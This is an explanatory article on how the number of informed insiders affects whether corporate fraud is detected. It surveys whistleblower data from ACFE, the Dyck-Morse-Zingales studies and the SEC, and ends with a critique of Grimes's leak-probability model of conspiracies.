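# How the number of insiders affects whether corporate wrongdoing is detected

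## Insiders, detection and the frauds that nobody sees

When a company breaks the law, somebody has to write the false entry, approve the payment or sign the test report, and other employees work close enough to notice. Any of them could reveal the wrongdoing, so the number of people who know ought to affect how long it stays secret. Economists, accountants, criminologists and psychologists have each studied part of this relationship, and their findings do not all agree.

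Suppose two companies run the same fraud, but 5 employees know about it at one and 500 at the other. If every employee who knows has the same small chance of revealing the fraud in a given year (the leak rate), and each acts independently, it will probably come out first at the second company, because each extra person raises the chance of exposure.

A fraud known to 500 people may still be no more likely to be exposed than one known to 5. An employee who knows that hundreds of colleagues also know may leave it to them to report the fraud, a tendency psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. She may also conclude that something so many people tolerate cannot be very wrong. Management may also have divided the work and the information so that most of the 500 see only their own part (compartmentalization), while each of the 5 knows the whole story and has the documents to prove it. The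 number of insiders also depends on whom the people running the fraud choose to tell. They can safely tell more people if they trust their staff or have a hold over them, so a fraud may have 500 insiders because those insiders were unlikely to expose it.

The idea that secrets are harder to keep when more people know them is old. In his chapter on conspiracies in *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius* (book III, chapter 6), Machiavelli warned that treachery or carelessness will give the secret away "whenever more than three or four persons are privy to it". But he also recorded that more than fifty people knew of the Pazzi plot against Lorenzo and Giuliano de' Medici, and nobody discovered it until the plotters struck. He advised conspirators to tell accomplices only at the last moment, so that they have no time to inform, and to put nothing in writing. A company can hardly follow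 this advice, since somebody has to maintain false written accounts every quarter.

### Who counts as knowing

An insider here means anyone who works for or in the company and could learn of the wrongdoing through that work. Insiders can hold very different positions. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing manager might approve invoices for packaging from a supplier that exists only on paper, and pocket the money. Such billing schemes are common. They appeared in 21% of the cases in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest worldwide survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators.

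The manager is a participant, an insider who knowingly takes part in the fraud. A warehouse supervisor has seen the paid invoices and knows that no packaging ever arrived. She has no part in the fraud, but she is an informed insider because she can recognise it and give someone else a usable account of it. The clerk who enters the invoices and releases the payments is an unwitting contributor, who helps carry out the fraud without suspecting anything. An analyst who thinks that packaging costs look high this year is an insider with a doubt, and has nothing yet that an investigator could use.

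One person takes part in the fraud, two (including the manager) could give a full account of it, and four have handled or seen some part of it. A report that a fraud "involved" a certain number of employees could refer to any of these counts. The clerk cannot reveal what he does not understand, so the difference matters for the chance of discovery.

He may come to understand it. If he rings the supplier with a query and the purchasing manager picks up the phone, the company has one more informed insider. Machiavelli tells of Milichus, the freedman of a conspirator against Nero. His master did not tell him the plan, but had him sharpen an old dagger and get bandages ready. Milichus worked out the rest and denounced him. Alasamenes, whom the Etolians sent to kill the Spartan tyrant Nabis, had better luck with 230 soldiers. They knew only that they had to obey him, and the march to Sparta did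 not reveal the plan to them.

### Detection without exposure

Wrongdoing is detected when someone able to act against it, inside or outside the company, learns of it. This happens if the warehouse supervisor goes to the internal auditors, who can stop the payments. Complaining to a friend in the canteen would not count. The supervisor is the initial detector, the person or body whose action first led to the discovery. People like her matter in practice because tips uncovered more of the frauds in the ACFE survey than any other method, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

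Exposure is detection that reaches people outside the company, such as regulators, courts, investors or the press. The manufacturer may prefer to dismiss its purchasing manager quietly, and many organisations do something close to that. ACFE found that victims did not refer 46% of cases to the police. Of these victims, 51% said internal discipline was punishment enough, and 35% cited fear of bad publicity. Referrals fell from 69% of cases in the 2008 edition to 54% in the 2026 edition. An organisation that avoids the police may still sue the thief or inform its regulator, so the 46% is not a measure of secrecy. It does mean that many frauds reported by insiders, then investigated and ended by management, leave little trace in public records.

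### Fraud against the company and fraud by the company

The same false invoices could instead fund a bribe to a public official, who in return awards the manufacturer a contract. The paperwork is the same, the clerk knows no more than before and the supervisor still sees an empty loading bay, but the company now profits from the fraud.

Hart, Jason-Lloyd and Cowdrey (1995), in *Occupational Crime*, contrasted corporate crime with occupational crime, which members of an organisation commit for their own benefit, often at the employer's expense. Researchers studied the two separately, focusing on individuals for occupational crime and on organisations for corporate crime. *Is occupational fraud "typical" white-collar crime?* attributes persistent assumptions about the "typical" offender to this split.

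An insider's position is very different when the company commits the wrongdoing than when it is the victim. If a colleague steals, a supervisor who finds out should have the company's support, at least in principle, because it is losing money. If the company pays bribes, falsifies its accounts or conceals a product defect, the managers she would report to may have ordered it, and her own bonus or job may depend on its continuing. An internal report can then reach only people who do not want to act, so it matters more whether the wrongdoing is exposed outside the company.

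The main datasets cover different kinds of fraud. ACFE counts only frauds that people commit against the organisation they work for. Its 2026 edition covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Of these, 90% involved the theft or misuse of the employer's assets, with a median loss of $100,000, and only 6% involved false financial statements, with a median loss of $1 million. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) covers reported frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. Its cases come from lawsuits by shareholders who alleged that a company had misled them, so it includes bribery or a concealed defect only if investors sued over the company's failure to disclose it.

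How often employees expose theft is therefore weak evidence of how often they expose false accounts. A theft from the till and a conspiracy in the finance department differ in who knows about them, who loses from them and whom a worried employee can tell.

### Only the frauds that came out

Both datasets also contain only frauds that somebody discovered, a defect that adding more cases would not fix. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case he or she had handled between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted it only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. This excludes frauds that investigators could not solve and those that nobody investigated.

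This is the selection problem, and it is severe for the question of group size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public record contains 20 frauds with few informed insiders and 60 with many. If companies committed 100 frauds of each kind, then 20% of the small-group frauds and 60% of the large-group ones came out, and the number of insiders matters enormously. But if companies committed 40 small-group frauds and 120 large-group ones, then half of each came out, and the number of insiders makes no difference to detection. A researcher who studies only the 80 known frauds cannot tell which of these cases is true.

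The same problem affects measured times to discovery. Honda's *Hiding in Good Times, Caught in Bad* covers about 55,700 records of misconduct by American financial advisers. The misconduct was formally reported an average of 28.5 months after it began, and sophisticated frauds took 58.6% longer. This average leaves out frauds that never came out. If those were better hidden, the true average is longer.

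### How many frauds stay hidden

Estimating how much fraud goes undetected requires an event that suddenly exposes frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen audited roughly a fifth of all large listed companies in the United States. All of these clients had to find a new auditor, while investors, journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were suspicious of every one of them.

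The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 clients of other auditors, all of them American listed companies with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because nobody had foreseen Andersen's fall, no company could have behaved better in expectation of it.

The method assumes that the same share of companies, *f*, commits fraud among former Andersen clients as among other auditors' clients. If ordinary scrutiny detects a fraud with probability *d*, the observed rate of fraud among the other auditors' clients is *f* × *d*. Among former Andersen clients it is *f*, assuming the new scrutiny exposed every fraud. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *d*. For securities frauds that auditors uncovered, the rates were 14 in 2,404 (0.58%) and 7 in 353 (1.98%), so *d*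 is 0.29.

Dyck and colleagues repeated this with three other measures of misconduct. The group counts below are calculated from their published totals and ratios.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud uncovered by auditors | 7 | 14 | 29% |
| Restated accounts, clerical errors excluded | 51 | 117 | 34% |
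| Securities class actions | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| Accounting enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 13 | 46 | 52% |

They put most trust in the first two measures, since a new auditor is well placed to catch false accounts but not, say, price fixing. Their main result, which pools those two measures, is that about one third of corporate frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later surfaced. Dividing that figure by one third gives an estimate that 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in any year, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

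The reliability of this estimate depends mostly on the two assumptions. One of them, that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, is surely false. The paper cites an estimate that a quarter of these clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. But if some of their frauds stayed hidden, the true share detected is lower than a third. It is also lower if the Enron scandal made auditors everywhere more watchful.

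The riskier assumption is that the two groups were equally honest, because if Andersen's clients were worse, the method would overestimate hidden fraud. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures for 1998–2000 and found that Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They had restated their accounts somewhat more often (16.4% against 13.7%), but chance could explain the gap. In 2004–2006, once the special scrutiny had faded, the ratio between the groups was close to 1 for SEC enforcement and for restatements. For class actions it was 0.63, which is statistically compatible with 1, but with only 53 cases this is weak evidence that the groups were equally honest.

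The estimate also depends on what counts as fraud. All the cases are allegations, and the companies settled the lawsuits before any court ruled on intent. Fortune (2023) noted that some legal observers would define alleged fraud more narrowly. Restatements are also an uncertain sign of fraud, because a cautious new auditor may insist on correcting an item that a more lenient one would have accepted, and the method then counts a change of judgement as a hidden offence. The estimate has also changed over time. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, an early draft of the same study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was engaged in fraud. A fair reading of the evidence is that between a quarter and a half of frauds are detected, which leaves at least half undetected.

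The Andersen study measures whether frauds were exposed to the public, and it does not assume that the hidden ones were secret inside the company. It suggests that employees are likely to find out and then leave, demand more pay for staying or steal from the company themselves. Many of the unexposed frauds therefore probably had insiders who knew and kept quiet, but nobody has counted how many there were per fraud.

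The study's closest evidence on the effect of insider numbers is a comparison by company size, a crude proxy because a fraud at a large company may be known to only three people. For class actions, the estimated share detected was 29% at companies with less than $750 million in assets and 47% at large companies. That would fit the idea that fewer employees mean fewer leaks, but Dyck and colleagues' explanation is that lawyers sue small companies less often because they have less money to pay out. For restatements, which do not depend on lawyers, the estimated share detected was higher at small companies (42%) than at large ones (34%).

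## Who brings corporate fraud to light

The number of employees who know about a fraud matters a great deal if employees are usually the ones who expose it. If journalists or analysts usually work the fraud out from published figures, a company could tell fewer employees and still be little safer from exposure.

The most detailed evidence on large companies comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which Dyck and colleagues published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. They tried to identify who first brought each of 216 alleged frauds to light. Among the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, employees exposed more than any other group, but only 17%.

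### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 frauds

The researchers began with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004 in a Stanford University database. American law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so an important fraud is unlikely to surface without one. But many of the suits have no merit, so the researchers used six filters to remove those.

The sample includes only alleged frauds that ended after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which made it harder for plaintiffs to demand a company's documents without evidence. It is also limited to American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which have enough money and insurance to make a serious lawsuit worthwhile. These restrictions left 501 suits.

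Next they removed suits that judges had dismissed, and suits that settled for less than $3 million, because earlier research suggested that companies pay small sums mainly to end nuisance suits. They also removed suits about misconduct by outsiders such as investment banks. Of the 230 that remained, they removed 14 in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made the optimistic statement at issue.

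In roughly four in ten of the 216 cases, the company did not have to correct its accounts, but investors complained that it had misled them in some other way. For example, CVS, a pharmacy chain, allegedly spoke well of its prospects for expansion without mentioning that a national shortage of pharmacists was forcing it to scale back. Many CVS employees may have noticed the shortage, but only someone who also followed what the company was telling investors could have recognised a fraud.

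### Deciding who came first

The researchers searched the news on each case from three months before the alleged fraud began until the settlement and found about 800 articles per case. A law student and at least one of the three researchers coded each case independently. A year later, the researchers coded all the cases again without looking at the earlier answers. They also sent 70 pages of evidence to colleagues at other universities and asked for corrections.

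Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the chain of events, even if someone else later supplied the most damaging details. In the Enron case, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which ran an article by the reporter Jonathan Weil on its front page, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press calls the Enron whistleblower.

To check the dates they had chosen, they looked at share prices. Shares fell by an average of 20% in the two days around each date, which suggests that the dates were usually when investors learned the bad news.

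Short sellers have no reason to admit that they spread bad news, so the researchers looked for unusual trading. They credited a case to short sellers if short selling in the three months before the revelation was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year. This raised the short sellers' count from 5 cases to 22 and took none away from employees. The rule is generous to short sellers, since a burst of short selling could also mean that traders had heard a rumour from inside the company.

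Dyck and colleagues credited a newspaper with detecting a fraud only if its story cited no source for the information, so a story that cited an anonymous employee counted as detection by an employee. But they warn that they cannot rule out secret tips from employees behind detections they credited to others. Such tips would make their figure for employees too low.

Ted Beatty's case shows how this could happen. Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, offered what he knew to a short seller, a plaintiffs' lawyer, a newspaper and the government, hoping one of them would pay. The *Wall Street Journal* later told his story, and the researchers list him as an employee whistleblower. If he had managed to stay out of the news, they might have credited the short seller or the newspaper instead.

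### Who the detectors were

In 64 of the 216 cases (30%), the company's managers or directors revealed the fraud themselves, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis that forced the company to restructure. The researchers excluded these cases and calculated their percentages from the other 152.

The table gives each group's share twice. The last column gives more weight to cases that led to larger fines and settlements, with a cap so that very large cases such as Enron do not dominate the results.

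| Initial detector | Cases | Share of 152 cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
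| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The result does not seem to be driven by doubtful judgments about who detected each fraud. In 112 of the 152 cases, the researchers had clear evidence of who the detector was, which they call a "smoking gun". Employees were the detectors in 19% of those 112 cases.

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to catch false accounts, were together the first to expose the fraud in only 17% of cases. Employees, who have no duty to look for fraud, were first in the same share. Industry regulators were first in twice as many cases as the SEC, often because they came across the fraud while checking something else, such as product safety.

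Still, 17% is a small share for employees, who are best placed to see fraud. Dyck and colleagues argue that hardly any fraud can happen without several employees knowing about it, and often helping, though most of them are not accomplices. If so, in most of the 126 cases that someone else revealed first, some employees already knew about the fraud and had not made it public.

Employees also vastly outnumber the other groups that expose fraud. Judging by the researchers' comparison group, about 20 analysts followed each company whose fraud an analyst exposed. These small groups exposed almost as many frauds as entire workforces did. Most employees never learn of the fraud, however, and the researchers did not count how many did.

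### How much inside knowledge helps

The researchers also tested what makes someone likely to be the detector. They applied a statistical model (a conditional logit) to the 152 cases to estimate how certain advantages changed the chance that a given type in the table, rather than one of the other nine, would detect the fraud first. The advantages were being able to earn money from exposing the fraud, being able to help a career by exposing it, and having access to inside information.

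To measure access, they went back to each case and recorded where the detector's information came from. Only employees and auditors had obtained most of theirs inside the company, so the test of inside information compares these two groups with the other eight.

Access to inside information raised the chance of being the detector by 15 percentage points. This is a large effect, because with ten types of potential detector in each case, the average chance is 10%. The gap is smaller in the raw counts, where employees and auditors each detected the fraud first in an average of 14% of cases, against 9% for each of the other types. The model's estimate is larger because much of the other types' success is attributed to financial rewards, which added 23 points, and career benefits, which added 11.5.

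When the researchers weighted the cases by size, the effect of inside information was no longer statistically different from zero. They conclude that the cost of gathering information is an obstacle only in smaller frauds, because outsiders will investigate when enough is at stake. If they are right, limiting the number of insiders does more to conceal a small fraud than a large one.

Their figures do not fully support this conclusion. The coefficient for access fell by only about a quarter (from 0.60 to 0.46), but its standard error rose by about 70% (from 0.21 to 0.35), so the effect may be almost as large in big frauds but harder to measure. In another version of the model, which also included the roles of auditors, the SEC and law firms, the effect remained significant even with the weighting. The media's share almost doubles when frauds are weighted by size, which is clearer evidence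 that outsiders matter more in large frauds.

Access to a company's books is not enough to ensure that fraud is exposed. Auditors see the books every year, yet they were the first to reveal the fraud in about a tenth of cases, and they had little to gain by doing so. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where somebody else revealed the fraud and 5% at large companies in general. Exposing a fraud also did not significantly help auditors win new clients.

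Journalists were in a better position. Within three years of breaking a fraud story, 24% had moved to a better job and 6% to a worse one, compared with 22% and 26% of colleagues in similar posts. The comparison includes only 17 journalists, so the exact figures matter little, but the direction is consistent with journalists being paid to expose wrongdoing.

### What employees gain and lose

Employees can sometimes earn a great deal by exposing a fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, anyone who reveals a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf, in what is called a *qui tam* suit, and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In the three such suits in the sample that had ended in payment, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

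Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for such a reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees were the first to expose 41% of healthcare frauds (7 of 17), against 14% in all other industries (19 of 135). A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005).

Rewards are not the only possible explanation, and the researchers tested three others:

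- Rewards might attract false accusations. But the share of suits that failed the researchers' filters was lower in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471).
- Employees in regulated industries might feel more responsible for the public. But the researchers found no sign that employees in regulated industries in general were more likely to be the detectors.
- Healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees can see what executives do. Employees were indeed less likely to be the detectors in industries with taller hierarchies, but allowing for this did not reduce the healthcare effect.

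The result on hierarchies suggests that a company's structure affects the chance that an employee will expose wrongdoing, presumably because it affects how many employees, and which ones, see it. However, the study did not measure who saw the wrongdoing, and tall hierarchies may discourage employees from speaking up for other reasons.

The healthcare figure is imprecise. With 7 cases out of 17, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 64%. The seven employee cases also probably don't represent seven separate decisions to speak up, because one executive, Donald McLendon, is the detector in both Columbia/HCA and Olsten. Not every case was about money. At HealthSouth, a hospital company, the detector was Weston Smith, a senior executive who seems to have come forward to limit his own legal liability. A court later sentenced him to 27 months in prison.

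Without a reward, employees who expose fraud seem to have more to lose than to gain. The researchers examined 27 employee cases in detail, one more than in their main count. The employee stayed anonymous in 10 of them (37%). In 14 of the 17 cases with a named employee (82%), the employee said the company had fired them, forced them out or sharply reduced their responsibilities. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, said he would not speak out again.

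These employees had also decided that speaking up was worthwhile, and colleagues who kept quiet may well have expected worse. The 82% figure therefore probably understates the harm a typical informed insider would face. However, it relies on the employees' own accounts, and some of them were suing their former employer.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress tried to protect employees of listed companies from dismissal for reporting fraud. Afterwards the employees' share of detections fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had encouraged employees to report fraud. The fall is weak evidence of a change in employees' behavior, because the later figure represents only 5 of 38 cases and the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which reduced every other share. Excluding the auditors' cases, the employees' share fell from 20%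 to 17%.

In healthcare, too, employees could account for a larger share of detections because they report fraud more often or because journalists, analysts and regulators find less of it. Employees' share of known frauds is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Rewards from the SEC

Dyck and colleagues recommended extending rewards to corporate fraud in general, and in 2010 Congress created such a programme at the SEC. The agency pays people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, and gives them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 48 people received a total of more than $60 million. The report does not give the share who were insiders, but it describes a few of the cases. In one, a group of employees exposed their employer's false statements about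 an investment project and shared more than $4.5 million.

The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the year to September 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) described the agency's whistleblower report for that year as "thin on details", like the previous year's.

Even an exact figure for insiders would not measure the share of frauds they bring to light, because the programme records only successful whistleblowers. It leaves out every fraud that an auditor, a journalist or the agency's own staff found without a whistleblower. It also counts people rather than frauds, and several people can share an award for one fraud. The 48 people who received awards in 2025 had contributed to 31 enforcement actions.

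Some award recipients did not bring the fraud to light either. One whistleblower in the SEC's 2025 examples explained complicated transactions to investigators who were already working on the case. Such help is valuable, and a company has good reason to fear it.

The number of tips is also a poor guide, because two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the agency received in fiscal 2025.

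The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, has stated that about 42% of its enforcement matters involve whistleblowers, according to Law360's *A Look At SEC CFTCs Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024). But a whistleblower may be a customer or a rival trader, and the figure also includes whistleblowers who join a case halfway through. Insiders must therefore account for less than 42% of the CFTC's detections, though we can't tell from this figure how much less.

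### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, established how many of the whistleblowers they studied were insiders. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project (an American group that supports whistleblowers) and the other by Wikipedia, and spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020.

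At least 27 of the 30 people (90%) worked for the organisation whose wrongdoing they revealed. Two were definitely outsiders. Harry Markopolos was an analyst who warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich investigated water pollution by a Californian utility. Nobody knows whether the source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak from an offshore law firm, was an insider.

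Beri and Baker started from lists of whistleblowers, and most people called whistleblowers are employees, so their finding doesn't show that employees bring 90% of wrongdoing to light. A fraud that an auditor or a short seller uncovered would rarely appear on such a list. They also point out that their cases are unusually famous and that all the tips succeeded. Only 53% of the organisations were businesses, and many of the others were government bodies, including intelligence agencies.

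In the study, at least 90% of the people who spoke up understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing, so they were informed insiders. Very few had seen only a fragment of it. Between 20% and 33% had taken part, so a company cannot assume that participants will stay silent. Some people who reported to the SEC were also implicated. In 2025, it reduced four whistleblower awards because the recipient had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

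Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but by their last report, more than 80% had gone outside it. Many internal warnings therefore seem to have failed before the public heard anything, and a company that deals with the first warning may never face exposure. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but the sample leaves out people who stayed silent, so it cannot be used to estimate how many insiders never report.

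Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of cases and financial ones in 27%. This seems to conflict with the healthcare result, where money appears to matter so much. But whistleblowers have an interest in presenting themselves as principled, and although Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case, they could not fully remove that bias. Rewards were also rarely available to the people in their sample.

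The two results are compatible in any case. An employee may want to report a fraud for moral reasons but be unable to afford the financial consequences. Between 57% and 67% of the 30 suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. A possible reward might bring forward people whose consciences already troubled them but who had a mortgage to pay.

### Fraud against the employer

Employees look somewhat more important in ACFE's 2026 survey of 2,402 cases. Tips brought 43% of the cases to light, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed about 24% of all cases.

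This figure is approximate because ACFE's shares for the sources of tips add up to 110%, presumably because some tips fitted more than one category. Scaling the shares down to total 100% would reduce the employees' part to between 21% and 22% of all cases. But 14% of tips were anonymous. If employees sent all of those and none were already counted as employee tips, the figure would be close to 30%.

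Insiders also uncover fraud by means other than tips. Internal audit uncovered another 15% of the frauds and management review 13%. Internal auditors and managers are insiders too, so insiders detected slightly more than half of the frauds in total. Most of these auditors and managers were presumably doing routine checks and had known nothing beforehand.

Because ACFE counts only frauds against the employer, the survey mainly measures how organisations discover fraud by their own people. Only 1% of its cases involved false accounts and nothing else.

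Most tips in the survey are also not leaks to the public. Whistleblowers who went to a person rather than a hotline most often chose their direct supervisor (32%). When investigators listed who had heard about the fraud after its discovery, they named the media in 1% of cases. These frauds count as detected because the employer learns of them, but very few become public.

When senior managers have ordered the fraud, an internal report may not lead to an investigation, and without one the case never reaches a fraud examiner who could enter it in the survey. So the 24% is not a reliable estimate for frauds that a company commits for its own benefit.

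### How large the insiders' share is

The answer depends mostly on what counts as detection by an insider. The table lists the main definitions, and every figure is a share of known frauds.

| What counts | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An employee came first | All 216 frauds at large companies | 12% |
| An employee came first | The 152 that the company did not disclose itself | 17% |
| An employee came first, or secretly prompted half of the detections by journalists, regulators and the SEC | The same 152 | 34% |
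| An employee came first, or managers or directors disclosed the fraud | All 216 | 42% |
| An employee gave the tip | ACFE's 2,402 cases | About 24% |
| An employee gave the tip, or internal audit or management review found the fraud | ACFE's 2,402 cases | About 52% |

Nobody has measured how many secret tips employees gave. Journalists, industry regulators and the SEC were first to detect the fraud in 50 of the 152 cases. If, for illustration, employees had secretly prompted 25 of those detections, their total would rise from 26 to 51, or 34% of all cases. Half is a high guess, since many regulators found the fraud through their own inspections.

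The 42% also needs careful interpretation, because a new chief executive who discovers and announces false accounts is an insider but usually was not keeping the secret. Telling fewer employees would not have prevented that discovery, and avoiding the appointment of a new chief executive would have been harder.

In some other collections of cases, the company itself was the source much more often. Dyck and colleagues report that it was the source in 71% of cases in an earlier study of SEC accounting enforcement, and in roughly half of the cases in two collections of corrected accounts. They attribute the difference to size, because the companies in their own sample are much larger and large companies attract more analysts and reporters. At smaller companies, discovery probably depends more on insiders.

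The evidence suggests that employees acting on their own initiative reveal about 12% to 34% of publicly known frauds by large companies. The lower half of that range is better supported because it relies on detections that the researchers could trace. For frauds against the employer, the share is about 21% to 30%. In both settings, people other than ordinary employees bring most known frauds to light.

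Employees are recorded as exposing 12% to 17% of the frauds that come to light. If only about a third of frauds at large companies are ever detected, employees expose just 4% to 6% of all frauds. Secret tips from employees could double that share.

None of these figures gives the chance that any one insider will speak. Calculating that would require knowing how many people knew about each fraud. If five employees knew about each of the 152 frauds, about 26 of those 760 people, or 3%, started the exposure. If 50 knew about each, the share would be 0.3%.

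## How leak risk adds up across the people who know

The 0.3% for frauds with 50 insiders each is a chance per fraud and doesn't account for how long the fraud lasts. Each employee has ten times as long to talk in a ten-year fraud as in a one-year fraud. Comparing frauds of different sizes and lengths requires a yearly leak rate and a rule for adding it up across people and years.

### The simplest model

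Call the leak rate p and the number of informed insiders n. One insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If the insiders act independently, the chance that all n of them stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that they all stay silent for t years is (1 − p)^(nt). The chance of at least one leak within t years is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

The table works this out for a leak rate of 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

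| Informed insiders | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years | Time until a leak is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 14 years |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 7 years |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 17 months |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 8 months |
| 500 | 99% | almost 100% | 7 weeks |

If p is fixed, the risk depends only on n times t, the number of person-years of knowledge. Ten people who keep a secret for ten years run the same risk as 100 people who keep it for one. At a leak rate of 1% per person per year, the chance of a leak reaches 50% after 69 person-years.

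Each extra person who knows a secret adds less to the risk of a leak than the one before, because it is more likely that someone else would leak it anyway. If five people know, a sixth raises the chance of a leak within a year by almost a full percentage point. If 500 know, one more raises it by less than a hundredth of a point. A company that wants to keep a secret therefore gains most from limiting the number of insiders while that number is still small.

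The count has to include people who have left. When an accountant who knows about false entries resigns, she still knows, and her successor has to find out too. Suppose a fraud always needs ten informed employees, and each stays for five years on average. After ten years about 30 people know, and they have accumulated about 200 person-years of knowledge, compared with 100 if nobody had left. At a leak rate of 1%, this raises the chance of a leak from 63% to 87%. (This assumes that former employees are as likely to talk as current ones. They have less to fear from the company, but they have also lost access to its documents.)

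### Grimes's model of conspiracies

Grimes made the best-known attempt to estimate a leak rate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (*PLOS ONE*, 2016). He was testing popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings, rather than studying companies' accounts. He assumed that the people involved generally want to keep the secret, and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to end it. He left out discovery by outsiders.

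His formula for the chance L that the secret comes out within t years has two parts:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who know, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The first part is the standard expression for a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at an average of φ per year.

To estimate p, Grimes used three American secrets that someone inside the organisation had exposed:

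- In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA).
- In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and did not give them penicillin after it had proved to be a cure.
- In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unscientific forensic testing at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

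For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and solved the formula for p.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He then applied the lowest of these rates to the supposed hoaxes. NASA employed 411,000 people at its peak in 1965. If all of them had known that the Moon landings were fake, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% after 3.68 years.

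The three cases show no consistent link between the size of a group and how soon its secret leaks. The FBI and PRISM secrets each lasted six years, although Grimes counted 60 times as many people for PRISM, which is why his per-person leak rate is 60 times higher for the FBI. The Tuskegee group was smaller than the PRISM group by his count, and its secret lasted four times as long, which fits the idea that larger groups leak sooner. But the Tuskegee group was also 13 times as large as the FBI group, and its secret lasted 19 years longer. Three cases are too few to disprove an effect of group size, but the effect in his results comes from his formula, not the data.

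### Two mistakes in the formula

Readers found one mistake within days. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as members die, such as 5,000 people whose number halves every ten years. His curve for the chance that their secret had been exposed rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that this curve can never fall, because an exposed secret can't become secret again. For each point on the curve, Grimes had used the number of people still alive at that time as if it had been the number from the start.

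In March 2016 the journal published a corrected formula, which adds up the risk year by year as the group changes. With this formula, the curve in the example keeps rising towards about 30%. Grimes (2016) noted in *Correction* that his conclusions stood because he had based them on a group of constant size.

The correction left the other mistake in place, and that mistake also affects groups of constant size. It is easy to find in the step-by-step derivation in Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a philosophy paper on whether big secrets must leak. There φ is first the average number of leaks per year, but a few lines later it is equal to the probability of at least one leak in a year. These are different quantities, since the average can be 2 or 10, well above the maximum probability of 1.

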